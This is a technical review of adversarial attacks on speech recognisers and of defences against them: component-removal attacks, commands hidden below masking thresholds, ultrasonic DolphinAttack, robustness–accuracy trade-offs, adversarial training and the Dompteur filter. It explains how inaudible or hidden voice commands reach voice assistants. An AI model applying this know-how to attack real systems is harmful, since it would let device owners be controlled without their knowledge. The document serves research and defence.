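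The seven target systems were two Google services (one for clean audio, one for phone calls), Facebook's Wit, DeepSpeech, DeepSpeech 2, CMU Sphinx and Microsoft's Azure speaker identification. On recordings of the 1,000 most common English words, both versions of the attack eventually caused errors on at least 85% of words in each of the five recognisers tested. They did so with less distortion than the GSM codec of older mobile networks adds to a call on average. The SSA version needed less distortion than the DFT version. It worked even though ordinary front ends do not use SSA, so the weakness is not specific to the DFT, and replacing the DFT with another decomposition would probably not remove it.

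Cruder damage to the audio worked much less well. White noise caused errors in only 35% of 100 one-word recordings sent to Google, and lowered their sound quality to 1.06 on a scale from 1 to 5. Deleting random frames caused errors in at most 71%, with a quality score of 1.7. This supports the claim that the choice of components matters as well as the amount of damage.

The team also altered single phonemes, the sounds that make up words, in 240 recorded sentences. A phoneme lasted only 31 milliseconds on average, but the errors often spread to the following words because recognisers use earlier words to predict later ones. The team estimated that one altered phoneme caused errors in about seven of the next ten words for Wit and two for Google's clean-audio service. Vowels were the most vulnerable to the DFT version. Azure's speaker identification was harder to fool, and an attacker would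 need to alter roughly one phoneme in every 33.

The team scored how similar each transcription was before and after the attack, with 1 meaning the same words. DeepSpeech, which used MFCCs, scored 0.4, and DeepSpeech 2, which used spectrograms, scored 0.7. They suggest that the different features could explain the gap. But the recognisers also differ in architecture, and DeepSpeech 2 ran without a language model, so this is weak evidence that spectrograms resist the attack better.

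The attack also worked over a phone call, when the researchers sent successful samples through AT&T's mobile network to an iPhone before transcription. The DFT version withstood the transmission better than the SSA version, and only the DeepSpeech and Wit recognisers consistently resisted the attack.

Abdullah and colleagues' claim that their attack needs no queries to the target has less support. In a later version of the paper, they report that samples made for Google's phone service would work on any other recogniser at least 42% of the time. They calculated this from how much distortion each recogniser tolerates and did not count actual errors. *Attacks as Defenses* (2022) provides better evidence. It uses a related attack to protect audio CAPTCHAs from bots, adding clipping and noise so that recognisers return no text at all. Samples made against Microsoft's Azure also worked in 93%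 of attempts on Google, 97% on IBM and 81% on Wit.ai, but samples made against IBM worked on Azure only 31% of the time.

### Whether people still understood the speech

To test intelligibility, the Kenansville team phoned people recruited online and asked them to transcribe a one-minute conversation with some parts altered. The final sample was 61 people. Mean accuracy was 0.98 for the untouched parts and 0.90 for the altered parts, with p = 0.024. The team had chosen a significance level of 0.01 in advance, so it reported no significant difference, but the difference would have been significant at the more common level of 0.05. Failing to detect a difference also does not show that there is none. People seem to have understood most of the altered speech but made somewhat more errors. A table in the same paper gives higher accuracy for the altered speech, 92% for a male voice and 100% for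 a female one, which is hard to reconcile with the mean of 0.90.

The attack looks weaker in later tests. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) tried the DFT version on newer recognisers with LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. At signal-to-noise ratios above 20 decibels the attack barely raised the WER, and at lower ratios people could easily hear the damage. The recordings in the original tests were of lower quality than LibriSpeech, so the attack may work best on speech that is already difficult to recognise. *DistriBlock* (2023) tried settings of 10, 15 and 25 decibels and found a threat only at 10, which damages the audio most. Recognisers probably depend less on weak components than they did in 2019, although these tests did not examine the front end's role.

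### Adversarial training against removed components

Retraining the model can in principle help against this attack, because the attack changes the features. The Kenansville team tested this on small models that recognised ten keywords. They trained five of them on audio with the weaker tones removed, using a different cut-off for each model, set as a percentage of the strongest tone.

| Tones removed in training | Accuracy on ordinary speech |
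|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Below 2% of the strongest | 78.6% |
| Below 4% | 70.2% |
| Below 8% | 57.2% |
| Below 16% | 47.4% |
| Below 32% | 37.8% |

Training made the models less sensitive to the attack, but even the mildest version lowered clean accuracy by more than six percentage points. The researchers warn against reading much into such a preliminary experiment, and note that their standard training settings may not have suited altered audio. If the models trained only on altered audio, as the description suggests, the mismatch with ordinary speech at test time may also have contributed to the loss. A front end that removed the same tones from all audio, in training and in use, would avoid that mismatch.

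More encouragingly, Google's service trained on noisy phone calls resisted the attack better than its service for clean audio. The team describes this training as "a rudimentary form of adversarial training". A difference between the two services' front ends, which Google does not publish, could also have contributed.

### Commands hidden below the masking threshold

The Kenansville attack removes sound. Optimisation attacks can instead add sound where a listener's ear will mask it, and can make the recogniser return a chosen sentence. The usual attack penalises the overall size of the perturbation δ. Qin and colleagues replaced that with a penalty on only the part that rises above the masking threshold:

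average over k of max(p_δ(k) − θ(k), 0),

where p_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k in decibels. A perturbation entirely below θ has a penalty of zero, however much energy it contains.

Schönherr and colleagues used hearing thresholds in a similar way to attack Kaldi with white-box access. They treated the front end as extra layers of the neural network and computed the gradient from the output back to the audio samples. They could do this because every step, including the DFT and the logarithm, has a usable derivative. Hand-designed features therefore do not stop an attacker with this access, and neither would a new front end that was equally easy to differentiate.

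The researchers allowed the perturbation to exceed the threshold by a chosen margin. For commands hidden in speech, a smaller margin made the added sound less audible but the attack less reliable. The table shows results after 500 search steps. A low WER means that Kaldi returned the attacker's text.

| Allowed margin | WER for the hidden text | Average excess over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold used | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
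| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.7% | 4.7 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

The attack's success rate of up to 98% comes from a separate test with up to 5,000 steps and a 40-decibel margin. Even with no margin, at least 91 of 100 attempts eventually succeeded, but each step can add noise. The perturbation still slightly exceeded the threshold with no margin, partly because a change at one frequency spills into its neighbours, so "hidden" describes it more accurately than "inaudible".

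Listening tests support this. Twenty-two people transcribed original and altered recordings in a soundproof room, with word error rates of 12.59% and 12.61% respectively, and none made out the hidden command. In a separate quality test, however, listeners usually rated the original higher. They could compare the two versions directly, which the victim of an attack normally could not.

Qin and colleagues came closer to an inaudible attack. They attacked Lingvo, a Google recogniser that takes filter-bank features, using 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings and a different target sentence for each. Lingvo returned every target sentence exactly, although it had transcribed only 58.6% of the clean recordings without error. Listeners judging one recording at a time reported noise in 23% of the altered recordings and 19% of the clean ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate was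 66% for recordings altered by an earlier attack that did not use masking.

The attack did less well when listeners compared recordings directly. They picked the clean recording as the more natural one 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They judged a clean and an altered recording identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for two copies of the same recording. Most listeners would not notice the perturbation in normal use, but it leaves audible traces.

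Playing adversarial audio in a room makes the perturbation much harder to hide, because echoes change both the perturbation and the speech that masks it. In simulated rooms, the nearly inaudible recordings never worked. A version optimised for many rooms succeeded about half the time, but people heard noise in 83% of those recordings, compared with 6% of clean ones. *Imperio* (2019) later made targeted attacks on Kaldi work through real loudspeakers, even in rooms unknown to the attacker and without a direct line to the microphone. *Disappeared Command* (2022) also presents an attack intended to work over the air, which searches for the shortest part of a recording in which to hide the perturbation.

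Newer recognisers no longer seem vulnerable to Kenansville, but they are still vulnerable to optimisation attacks. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) found that Whisper and NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet were the most robust to ordinary disturbances, but that Canary and Parakeet were highly vulnerable to perturbations computed for a particular recording. Tolerance of noise is therefore a poor guide to how well a recogniser resists an attacker who can search for the worst perturbation.

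### Perturbations at high frequencies

Speech has little energy at high frequencies, so a perturbation there can be large relative to the speech but weak in absolute terms. *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (Nielsen and Tan, 2022) compares the spectra of a clean and an attacked recording of "I don't know you from Adam". The difference stood out most in the upper range, where MFCCs have their coarsest resolution. The comparison covers only one sentence, and it does not mean that most of the perturbation's energy lies in that range.

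The logarithm is a likely explanation. The derivative of log E is 1/E, so a small change in energy affects the feature most where the energy is lowest. An attacker who follows the gradient will find sensitive features in the weak upper bands, even though those bands are wide.

Nielsen and Tan used the pattern to detect attacks. They reversed the mel scale, giving high frequencies the fine resolution that low ones usually have, and trained a small neural network to separate attacked audio from clean audio. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On white-box attacks, the reversed features scored 0.98 and MFCCs 0.94. When the network was trained on white-box attacks and tested on black-box ones, the reversed features scored 0.95 and MFCCs 0.58. With the training and test attacks swapped, the scores were only 0.67 and 0.53.

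Detection with MFCCs also scored higher in pauses (0.97) than during speech (0.83), which makes sense because a pause contains little sound to cover the perturbation. But the white-box attack in this study did not use masking thresholds, and an attack that did would add little sound to pauses. Background noise made detection considerably worse. The study supports using separate features for a detector, but does not show that the recogniser should use them.

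### Ultrasonic commands and the microphone

Some attacks are completely inaudible but have little to do with features. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, carried voice commands on ultrasound, above the 20,000 Hz limit of human hearing. A perfect microphone would pass this ultrasound to a filter that removes it. Real microphones also produce a small amount of the square of their input. If m is the voice signal and the ultrasound has the form (1 + m)·cos(ωt), its square contains

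(1 + m)²/2 = 1/2 + m + m²/2.

The term m is the original voice, now at audible frequencies. The low-pass filter removes the remaining ultrasound and leaves the voice in the recording.

The attack worked on at least one function of each of 16 kinds of device, covering seven speech recognition systems. Its range varied from 2 centimetres for one iPhone to 175 centimetres for another. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports an attack using the same effect that had a 100% success rate on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres.

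Changing the features alone would not stop these attacks. The recording already contains a voice that a person would understand on playback when it reaches the front end, so even features that matched human hearing perfectly would represent the command. Stopping the attacks requires a microphone that suppresses ultrasound, or a detector that looks for traces such as the extra term m²/2. Zhang and colleagues proposed hardware and software defences, and showed that a classifier could distinguish the recovered voices from genuine ones. A fair test of a new front end should therefore leave out ultrasonic attacks.

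### Discarding more and discarding less

Features must keep more of the sound to stop distorted commands but discard more to stop masked perturbations, so a simple change can easily help with one problem and worsen the other. Finer bands above 4,000 Hz would separate some sounds that now have the same features, but would also give an optimisation attack more weak components to manipulate. Wider bands would have the reverse effect.

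The two aims are compatible in theory because they concern different parts of the sound. Ideally, two recordings would have the same features exactly when people hear them as the same. For example, if the front end always removed masked components, an attacker's changes to them would not affect the transcription. Such a front end is difficult to build because the surrounding sound and the playback volume affect which components are masked.

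Hearing thresholds also cannot identify components of speech that people hear but do not need for understanding the words, and the Kenansville attack can remove those too. Abdullah and colleagues compare these components to patterns in images that people overlook but that help a classifier reach the right answer. If weak components of speech carry information about the words, a front end that discards them will lower accuracy on clean audio.

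## Why changing the features tends to cost accuracy

Researchers can mean three things when they say that robustness trades off against accuracy. The strongest claim is that no recogniser could be both highly accurate and highly robust, however much data it learned from. A weaker claim is that such a recogniser could exist, but today's training methods and limited data fail to produce it. The third is an engineering claim that any new front end starts at a disadvantage because developers have tuned their systems around mel-band features for decades. Abdullah and colleagues argue from the history of the techniques, which supports only the engineering claim. More data or more tuning could remove the second and third obstacles, but not a limit in principle.

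### What discarding information does to accuracy

In principle, the best possible recogniser using extracted features can't make fewer errors than the best possible one using the raw sound. A recogniser that works from features computes g(φ(x)), where x is the sound, φ extracts the features and g is the rest of the recogniser, so its output is still a function of x.

Suppose a recogniser must choose between two words, and only four sounds ever occur, all equally often. The speaker meant the first word in 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of cases, respectively. If the recogniser can tell all four sounds apart, its lowest possible error is the average of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, or 25%. A front end that gives two or more sounds the same features cannot lower this error, but it can raise it. Merging the first two sounds leaves it at 25%, because the first word is the best answer for both. Merging the first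 and third raises it to 30%, because their best answers differ and the recogniser can no longer tell them apart.

Real models don't reach the lowest possible error, because they learn from a limited number of examples. Discarding irrelevant detail can therefore help, because the model doesn't have to learn to ignore it. *Phonetic Error Analysis of Raw Waveform Acoustic Models* (Loweimi, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports both a case where discarding detail helped and one where it hurt, using TIMIT, a small collection of American English read aloud. The paper gives phone error rates, which are like the WER but count individual speech sounds. A system with mel-band features and three measures of pitch had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 15.3% to 15.8% for networks that took the audio samples directly. After pre-training on a larger collection of newspaper text read aloud, the networks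 using raw samples did better, with 12.3% to 12.6% compared with 13.1% for mel bands.

The accuracy lost by changing the front end therefore depends on how much data the recogniser is trained on, and a loss measured on a small collection may disappear on a large one. Both kinds of system also confused the same groups of sounds, such as plosives (like "t") with fricatives (like "s"). Loweimi and colleagues conclude that most of these confusions occur because the sounds themselves are similar, so a new front end is unlikely to remove them.

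### A task in which robustness and accuracy conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument for a limit in principle. It uses an artificial task in which a classifier must guess a label, either +1 or −1, from one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each an independent random number with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

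An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift all the weak features against the label, moving their mean from 0.03 to −0.03 and making the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift cannot flip the strong feature, whose value is +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer combination of features can do better. If a classifier errs on a fraction δ of ordinary inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most 19δ.

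| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The attacker can make the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Some inputs have a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. Without an attack, this pattern arises mostly when the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which happens for 5% of inputs labelled −1. An accurate classifier must therefore predict −1. Under attack, the same pattern appears for 95% of inputs labelled +1, and the classifier gets them all wrong. Predicting +1 instead would gain 95 points of robust accuracy for every 5 points of ordinary accuracy lost, hence the factor of 19.

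The researchers also trained simple classifiers on images of handwritten digits, using only the features that were relatively well correlated with the label. These classifiers were robust without any adversarial training, which is encouraging for a redesign of the front end. But accuracy rose and robustness fell as the researchers added weakly correlated features, so the restriction that made the classifiers robust also made them less accurate.

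Whether speech has this structure is less clear. The weak components that the Kenansville attack removes resemble the weak features in the proof, because each carries little information but a recogniser can combine them. However, the proof requires the strong feature to be wrong some of the time. If it were always right, a classifier could ignore the weak features without losing accuracy. People transcribe speech well without the components that masking makes inaudible, so the audible part must be nearly sufficient for human-level accuracy. Any unavoidable loss of accuracy from ignoring inaudible sound would then affect only what recognisers gain beyond human level. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may beat people on some benchmarks by using such weak features.

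### Whether more data or better training removes the conflict

Later work attributes much of the conflict to how models learn. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that pictures of different classes are well separated in real image datasets. They proved that a classifier whose output changes slowly around each picture could therefore be both accurate and robust on these benchmarks. They think accuracy drops because current training methods either fail to produce such a classifier or produce one that generalises poorly to new pictures. They measured only images, and recordings of similar words may lie closer together than pictures of different classes do.

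In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue that accuracy and robustness must be compatible, because people are both accurate and robust to perturbations they cannot perceive. They attribute the observed conflict between the two goals to a shortage of data, and show that even correct extra examples can make a model worse.

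Their argument works even for a model as simple as a weighted sum. Suppose the true rule is 10a + b, and the model's training data includes no examples that involve a or b. Like many large models, it ends up with the smallest weights that fit its data, so both are 0. Now add one correct example, a = 1, b = 1, with the answer 11. The smallest weights that fit are 5.5 and 5.5. The weight for a is now closer to its true value, but the error in the weight for b has grown from 1 to 4.5. If b varies much more than a in ordinary use, with a variance of 10 compared with 1, the average squared error rises from 110 to about 223. A second example with a different ratio of a to b would correct both weights and bring the error to zero.

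Adversarial training likewise adds correctly labelled examples that are all close to existing ones, and fitting them can make a model less accurate on other inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues tested a remedy called robust self-training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. An ordinary model first labels 500,000 extra images, and a second model then trains adversarially on both the original and extra images. They combined this with plain adversarial training and with TRADES, a method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). TRADES splits the error under attack into inputs that the model gets wrong even without an attack and inputs that it gets right but that lie too close to a decision boundary.

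| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images improved both kinds of accuracy, but adversarial training still lowered ordinary accuracy. An ordinary model that also used the extra images reached 96.4%, which was 4.6 percentage points higher than the adversarially trained model. Without the extra images, the difference was 7.9 points. The effect on accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. Training against small rotations and shifts of the image slightly raised ordinary accuracy, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

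The question remains open. In October 2026, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* still described the trade-off as hard to handle and traced it to the features that models learn. But the evidence that a shortage of data contributes to the trade-off is encouraging for speech, because unlabelled recordings are plentiful.

### Becoming blind to changes that matter

Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues, also from 2020, that robustness and accuracy conflict even with unlimited data if the attacker's changes are large enough to alter the correct answer. With smaller changes, the conflict eventually disappears as more data is added.

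Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways a classifier can fail. It is too sensitive if its answer changes when the input's meaning doesn't, as in an ordinary adversarial example. It is too invariant if its answer stays the same when the meaning changes. Defenders can easily make a classifier too invariant without noticing.

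Researchers tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of the test images correctly even if each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then changed images within this limit so that people would see a different digit. On 100 images altered by a program, the classifier returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On 50 images that a researcher altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but the guarantee also covered changes that should have changed the classifier's answer.

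Other defended models had the same problem. When images were altered by up to 0.3 and people relabeled them, an undefended classifier agreed with people on 33% of the images, while an adversarially trained one agreed on none. Training against larger perturbations increased the disagreement.

Changing the features tends to reduce accuracy because small changes in speech can matter more than large ones. The word "clock" starts with a brief burst of noise that "lock" lacks. If this burst lasts 40 milliseconds in a 400-millisecond word and has a tenth of the word's typical amplitude, its power is a hundredth of the word's while it lasts and a thousandth when averaged over the whole word. Adding or removing the burst is therefore a change at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels. A steady hum at a ratio of 20 decibels has ten times as much power, but it wouldn't make anyone mistake one word for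 the other.

A recogniser that ignores every change as weak as the hum will also ignore the burst and transcribe "set the clock" as "set the lock". If the defender lowers the limit so that the recogniser still detects the burst, an attacker can still use perturbations as strong as the hum, so no limit on power alone can solve the problem. A front end that removed all weak components would also fail, because it would give both words nearly the same features, and an attacker could exploit that similarity.

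A limit based on masking should work better, since the burst usually follows a moment of near-silence, which does little to mask it. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance measure that always agrees with meaning is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, so designers of a front end cannot fully determine in advance which differences matter. In their experiments, training on slightly rotated and shifted images of digits made robust models agree with people more often, though still less often than an undefended model did.

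### The record of designed and learned features

The engineering claim is easier to test, because researchers have been replacing the mel-band front end for years, mostly to improve accuracy. *MelT* (2026), a paper on computing mel features faster on graphics processors, credits the mel-band design to Davis and Mermelstein and notes that it has been stable for four decades.

Direct comparisons of MFCCs with mel-band energies provide limited evidence. *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* (2018) reports speaker-identification error rates of 0.99% for MFCCs and 0.86% for mel bands on TIMIT, and 2.02% and 1.55% on LibriSpeech. These figures fit the general move away from MFCCs, but the two systems used different kinds of neural network and neither was transcribing speech, so the results don't show how much the cosine transform affects transcription.

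Learned filterbanks still use frequency bands, but training chooses them. SincNet learns only the position and width of each band, while LEAF also learns the later steps, including compression and normalisation. In *LEAF*, Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021) found that LEAF outperformed mel bands across eight classification tasks involving speech, music and animal sounds, none of which required transcription. According to *MelT*, LEAF needs roughly 300 times as much computation as a fixed mel spectrogram. *EfficientLEAF* (2022) cut LEAF's computation to 3% of the original but, as quoted in *MelT*, concluded that both versions "fail to consistently outperform a fixed mel filterbank".

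Results for speech recognition are mixed too. In *Interpretable Convolutional Filters with SincNet* (2018), SincNet beat mel bands on TIMIT and on DIRHA, a collection with noise and echoes. Three later studies from RWTH Aachen University used stronger recognition models and more data, and mel bands did slightly better in all three. *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor* (Vieting, Schlüter and Ney, 2023) and *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* used LibriSpeech. *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Vieting, Kannen and colleagues, 2025) used 311 hours of telephone conversations. The table gives the best learned front end in each comparison, with phone error rates for TIMIT and results on the harder test set for LibriSpeech.

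| Test | Error with mel bands | Error with learned features |
|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, 2018 | 18.3% | 17.2% |
| DIRHA, 2018 | 40.1% | 37.2% |
| LibriSpeech, 2023 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| LibriSpeech, 2025 | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Telephone calls, 2025, usual training | 11.5% | 12.4% |
| Telephone calls, 2025, improved training | 11.2% | 11.3% |

The learned features in the last two rows fitted the training data too closely, and SpecAugment, the usual remedy, suited mel bands better. SpecAugment hides random blocks of the features during training so that the model doesn't rely too much on any one part. Hiding a block of mel values removes a range of frequencies, because neighbouring values describe neighbouring frequencies. Learned filters come in an arbitrary order, so hiding a block of them removes no particular range, and the network can also pass information around the hidden block.

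The researchers instead hid parts of the spectrum first, converted the result back into sound, and gave that to the learned front end. They had originally chosen the length of the hidden stretches to suit mel bands. Doubling the maximum length left the word error rate with mel bands at 12.8% on their development data but reduced it from 13.2% to 12.8% with learned features. Together with random changes of tempo, these adjustments shrank the gap on the test data from 0.9 percentage points to 0.1. Nearly all of the apparent loss of accuracy with learned features therefore came from training methods that developers had tuned for mel bands.

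On LibriSpeech, some of the gap remained even when *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* masked parts of the spectrum in the same way. Its learned front ends also lengthened training by 6% to 106%. Keeping the phase did not help, as the word error rate on the harder test set was 6.0% with phase and 5.9% without it. This is consistent with evidence that people make little use of phase within a frame.

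Learned filters often resemble designed ones. In the 2023 study, one front end that started from random values learned narrow bands spaced much like those of human hearing. It also learned some wide, irregular filters, but removing the 20 least selective of its 150 filters did not affect accuracy. Another front end, taken from the speech model wav2vec 2.0, was just as accurate even though the bands in its first layer were spaced almost evenly in hertz. Accurate recognition therefore does not seem to require the mel scale. But these designers optimised for accuracy alone, and a front end that must also resist attacks has less freedom.

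### Why features that resist noise can fail against attackers

Engineers have also designed features for noisy conditions. Power-normalised cepstral coefficients (PNCC) estimate the slowly changing background in each band, suppress it, and replace the logarithm with a root. Per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN), which LEAF uses, divides the energy in each band by a running average of that band's recent energy. Features designed to handle noise may not also resist adversarial audio.

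An attacker can do more damage than random noise of the same size, because the attacker chooses the direction of each change. Suppose a recogniser's decision depends on the sum of 10,000 values, and each value changes by 0.01. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the sum typically moves by about 1. If an attacker makes every change in the same direction, the sum moves by 100. A feature that halves the effect of each change is very useful against noise, but the attacker can still move the sum by 50.

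Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020), in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, compared the effects of white noise and adversarial noise on one recogniser. White noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels raised its word error rate from 18.6% to 21.3%, and adversarial noise raised it to 89.9%. The comparison is rough because they added the adversarial noise directly to the log-mel features and did not match the strength of the two kinds of noise.

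PCEN can also preserve the weakness of the logarithm in quiet bands. In simplified form, with common settings, it computes

√(E/M + 2) − √2,

where E is the energy in a band and M its running average. Take again the loud band with an energy of 1,000,000 and the quiet one with 100, hold both steady for a while, and then add 300 to each. The loud band's feature hardly changes from its usual value of 0.32. The quiet band's E/M jumps from 1 to about 4, and its feature rises from 0.32 to about 1.03. The change fades as the running average catches up, but an attacker can vary the perturbation to stay ahead of it. PCEN is also as easy to differentiate as the usual front end, so it would not stop an optimisation attack.

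PNCC and PCEN may still offer some protection against attacks. Nobody seems to have published a test of either against an adaptive attacker.

### What adversarial training does to clean accuracy

Adversarial training does not change feature extraction, but it gives the most direct measurements of how much accuracy speech recognition loses when it is made more robust. Abdullah and colleagues call the usual loss of accuracy on clean audio "label leaking". Kürzinger and colleagues use the term for cases where the perturbation follows such a simple pattern that the model can easily recover the original label. The loss of accuracy is often real, but it needs an explanation other than label leaking in this second sense.

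*Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018), an early experiment, added adversarial examples to the training data for Aurora-4, a test with clean, noisy and distorted recordings. The average word error rate fell from 11.05% to 9.49%, with the largest improvement on recordings that were both noisy and distorted, but the rate on clean recordings rose from 3.21% to 3.51%.

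Kürzinger and colleagues reported an improvement even on ordinary speech. They trained a recogniser on recorded talks and added adversarial noise to a small share of the data in the later stages of training. Its WER on unaltered talks was 16.5%, compared with 18.3% for the baseline, and its WER under attack fell from about 90% to below 60%. This is limited evidence against a trade-off because the baseline was a different model, with 50 million parameters compared with 14 million for the adversarially trained one. The smaller model might have done better even with ordinary training, but the researchers don't report testing this.

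Results from other audio tasks make an improvement in accuracy plausible. A survey of keyword detection, *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021), describes adversarial examples as an effective way to reduce both false alarms and missed keywords. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) found that perturbations of a suitable strength improved results on unaltered recordings for two model designs. Tsipras and colleagues offer an explanation based on image experiments. Adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when the training set was small, because it effectively added data, but lowered accuracy when the training set was larger.

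The most thorough recent evidence from speech shows a clear loss of accuracy. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations that adapt a public recogniser to their own data and keep the adapted model private. An attacker can compute perturbations on the public model and use them on the private one without querying it. The researchers tested four public models in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, with perturbations at a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 decibels.

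| Training of the private model | Average WER on clean speech | Average WER under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

Standard adversarial training caused about 25% more errors on clean speech. TransferBreaker caused about 15% more and protected better against this attack, mainly because it trains on a narrower set of perturbations. Half of them come from the public model alone, and the rest combine information from the public and private models. TransferBreaker also penalises the private model when its internal representation of an attacked recording is very different from that of the clean one.

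A narrower set of perturbations reduces accuracy less, but an attacker can more easily find a perturbation outside it. Nafez and colleagues also trained on perturbations from the public model alone. For Polish and Portuguese on three of the models, this gave an average clean WER of 15.2%, compared with 17.2% for standard adversarial training and 15.8% for the full method. An adaptive attacker who used the same defence to train a substitute for the private model then raised the WER to 57%, compared with 43% for the same kind of attacker against the full method.

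The loss of accuracy also varied greatly between models. With TransferBreaker, the clean WER of one Whisper model in Portuguese rose only from 12.6% to 12.7%, and its WER under attack fell from 75.8% to 19.3%. For a wav2vec 2.0 model in Polish, the clean WER rose from 12.2% to 16.8%. By comparison, replacing mel bands with learned features raised WER by less than one percentage point in the experiments on LibriSpeech and telephone calls. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that new features alone reduce accuracy only slightly, and that most of the loss comes from making a recogniser ignore what an attacker can change.

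## Removing what people cannot hear before recognition

In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) built a front end that deletes masked sound and fitted it to Kaldi, which several of them had earlier attacked with hidden perturbations. They aimed to make any successful attack so noisy that a listener would notice it. They did not expect Dompteur to prevent attacks, because an attacker can always replace a recording with the spoken command itself, and a recogniser that rejected such input would also reject genuine users.

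### How Dompteur filters speech

Dompteur adds two filters to Kaldi. One is a band-pass filter that sets everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz to zero. Dompteur puts the range of the human voice at roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz, so the filter keeps nearly all of it.

The second filter is a mask based on hearing thresholds. For each frame n and frequency k, it compares the level of the sound, S(n, k), with the threshold H(n, k), which comes from the model of hearing in the MPEG-1 compression standard. It keeps the component if

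S(n, k) > H(n, k) + Φ

and otherwise sets it to zero. The margin Φ, in decibels, is adjustable. At Φ = 0 the mask deletes only what people should be unable to hear, and a larger margin deletes more.

Suppose the surrounding sound puts the threshold at 40 decibels for some frequency. With no margin, Dompteur deletes any component below 40 decibels at that frequency, so an attacker who raises one from 35 to 39 changes nothing. With a margin of 12 decibels, a component must exceed 52 decibels to be kept, about 16 times the power at the threshold. Anything the attacker adds there has to be clearly audible to have an effect. But Dompteur then also deletes parts of the speech between 40 and 52 decibels, which people can hear and which may help to identify the words.

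The researchers retrained the recogniser from scratch on filtered speech, so that it learned to work with the sound the filters leave in. The filters add little computation.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Eisenhofer and colleagues trained on about 81 hours of people reading from the Wall Street Journal and tested on 333 sentences (42 minutes of audio). They trained three models for each setting and reported results for the best one.

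| Front end | WER on clean speech |
|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi | 5.90% |
| Band-pass filter only | 5.55% |
| Mask only, no margin | 6.50% |
| Mask only, 14 dB margin | 8.05% |
| Both filters, no margin | 6.10% |
| Both filters, 14 dB margin | 7.83% |

The improvement from the band-pass filter is small enough to be partly luck. Forty-two minutes of speech at an ordinary reading speed is about 6,000 words, so 0.35 percentage points is about 20 words. The researchers also chose this band because it scored best of the many they tried. Among the others, the 500 to 7,000 Hz band had a WER of 6.50%, while the narrower 500 to 5,000 Hz band did slightly better, at 6.33%, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here. Still, removing the top 1,000 Hz evidently did not reduce accuracy.

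The mask more clearly reduces accuracy. With no margin, it increased errors by about a tenth, with or without the band-pass filter. With a margin of 14 decibels, it increased them by 36% to 41%. This is consistent with masked sound carrying little information about the words and quiet but audible sound carrying more.

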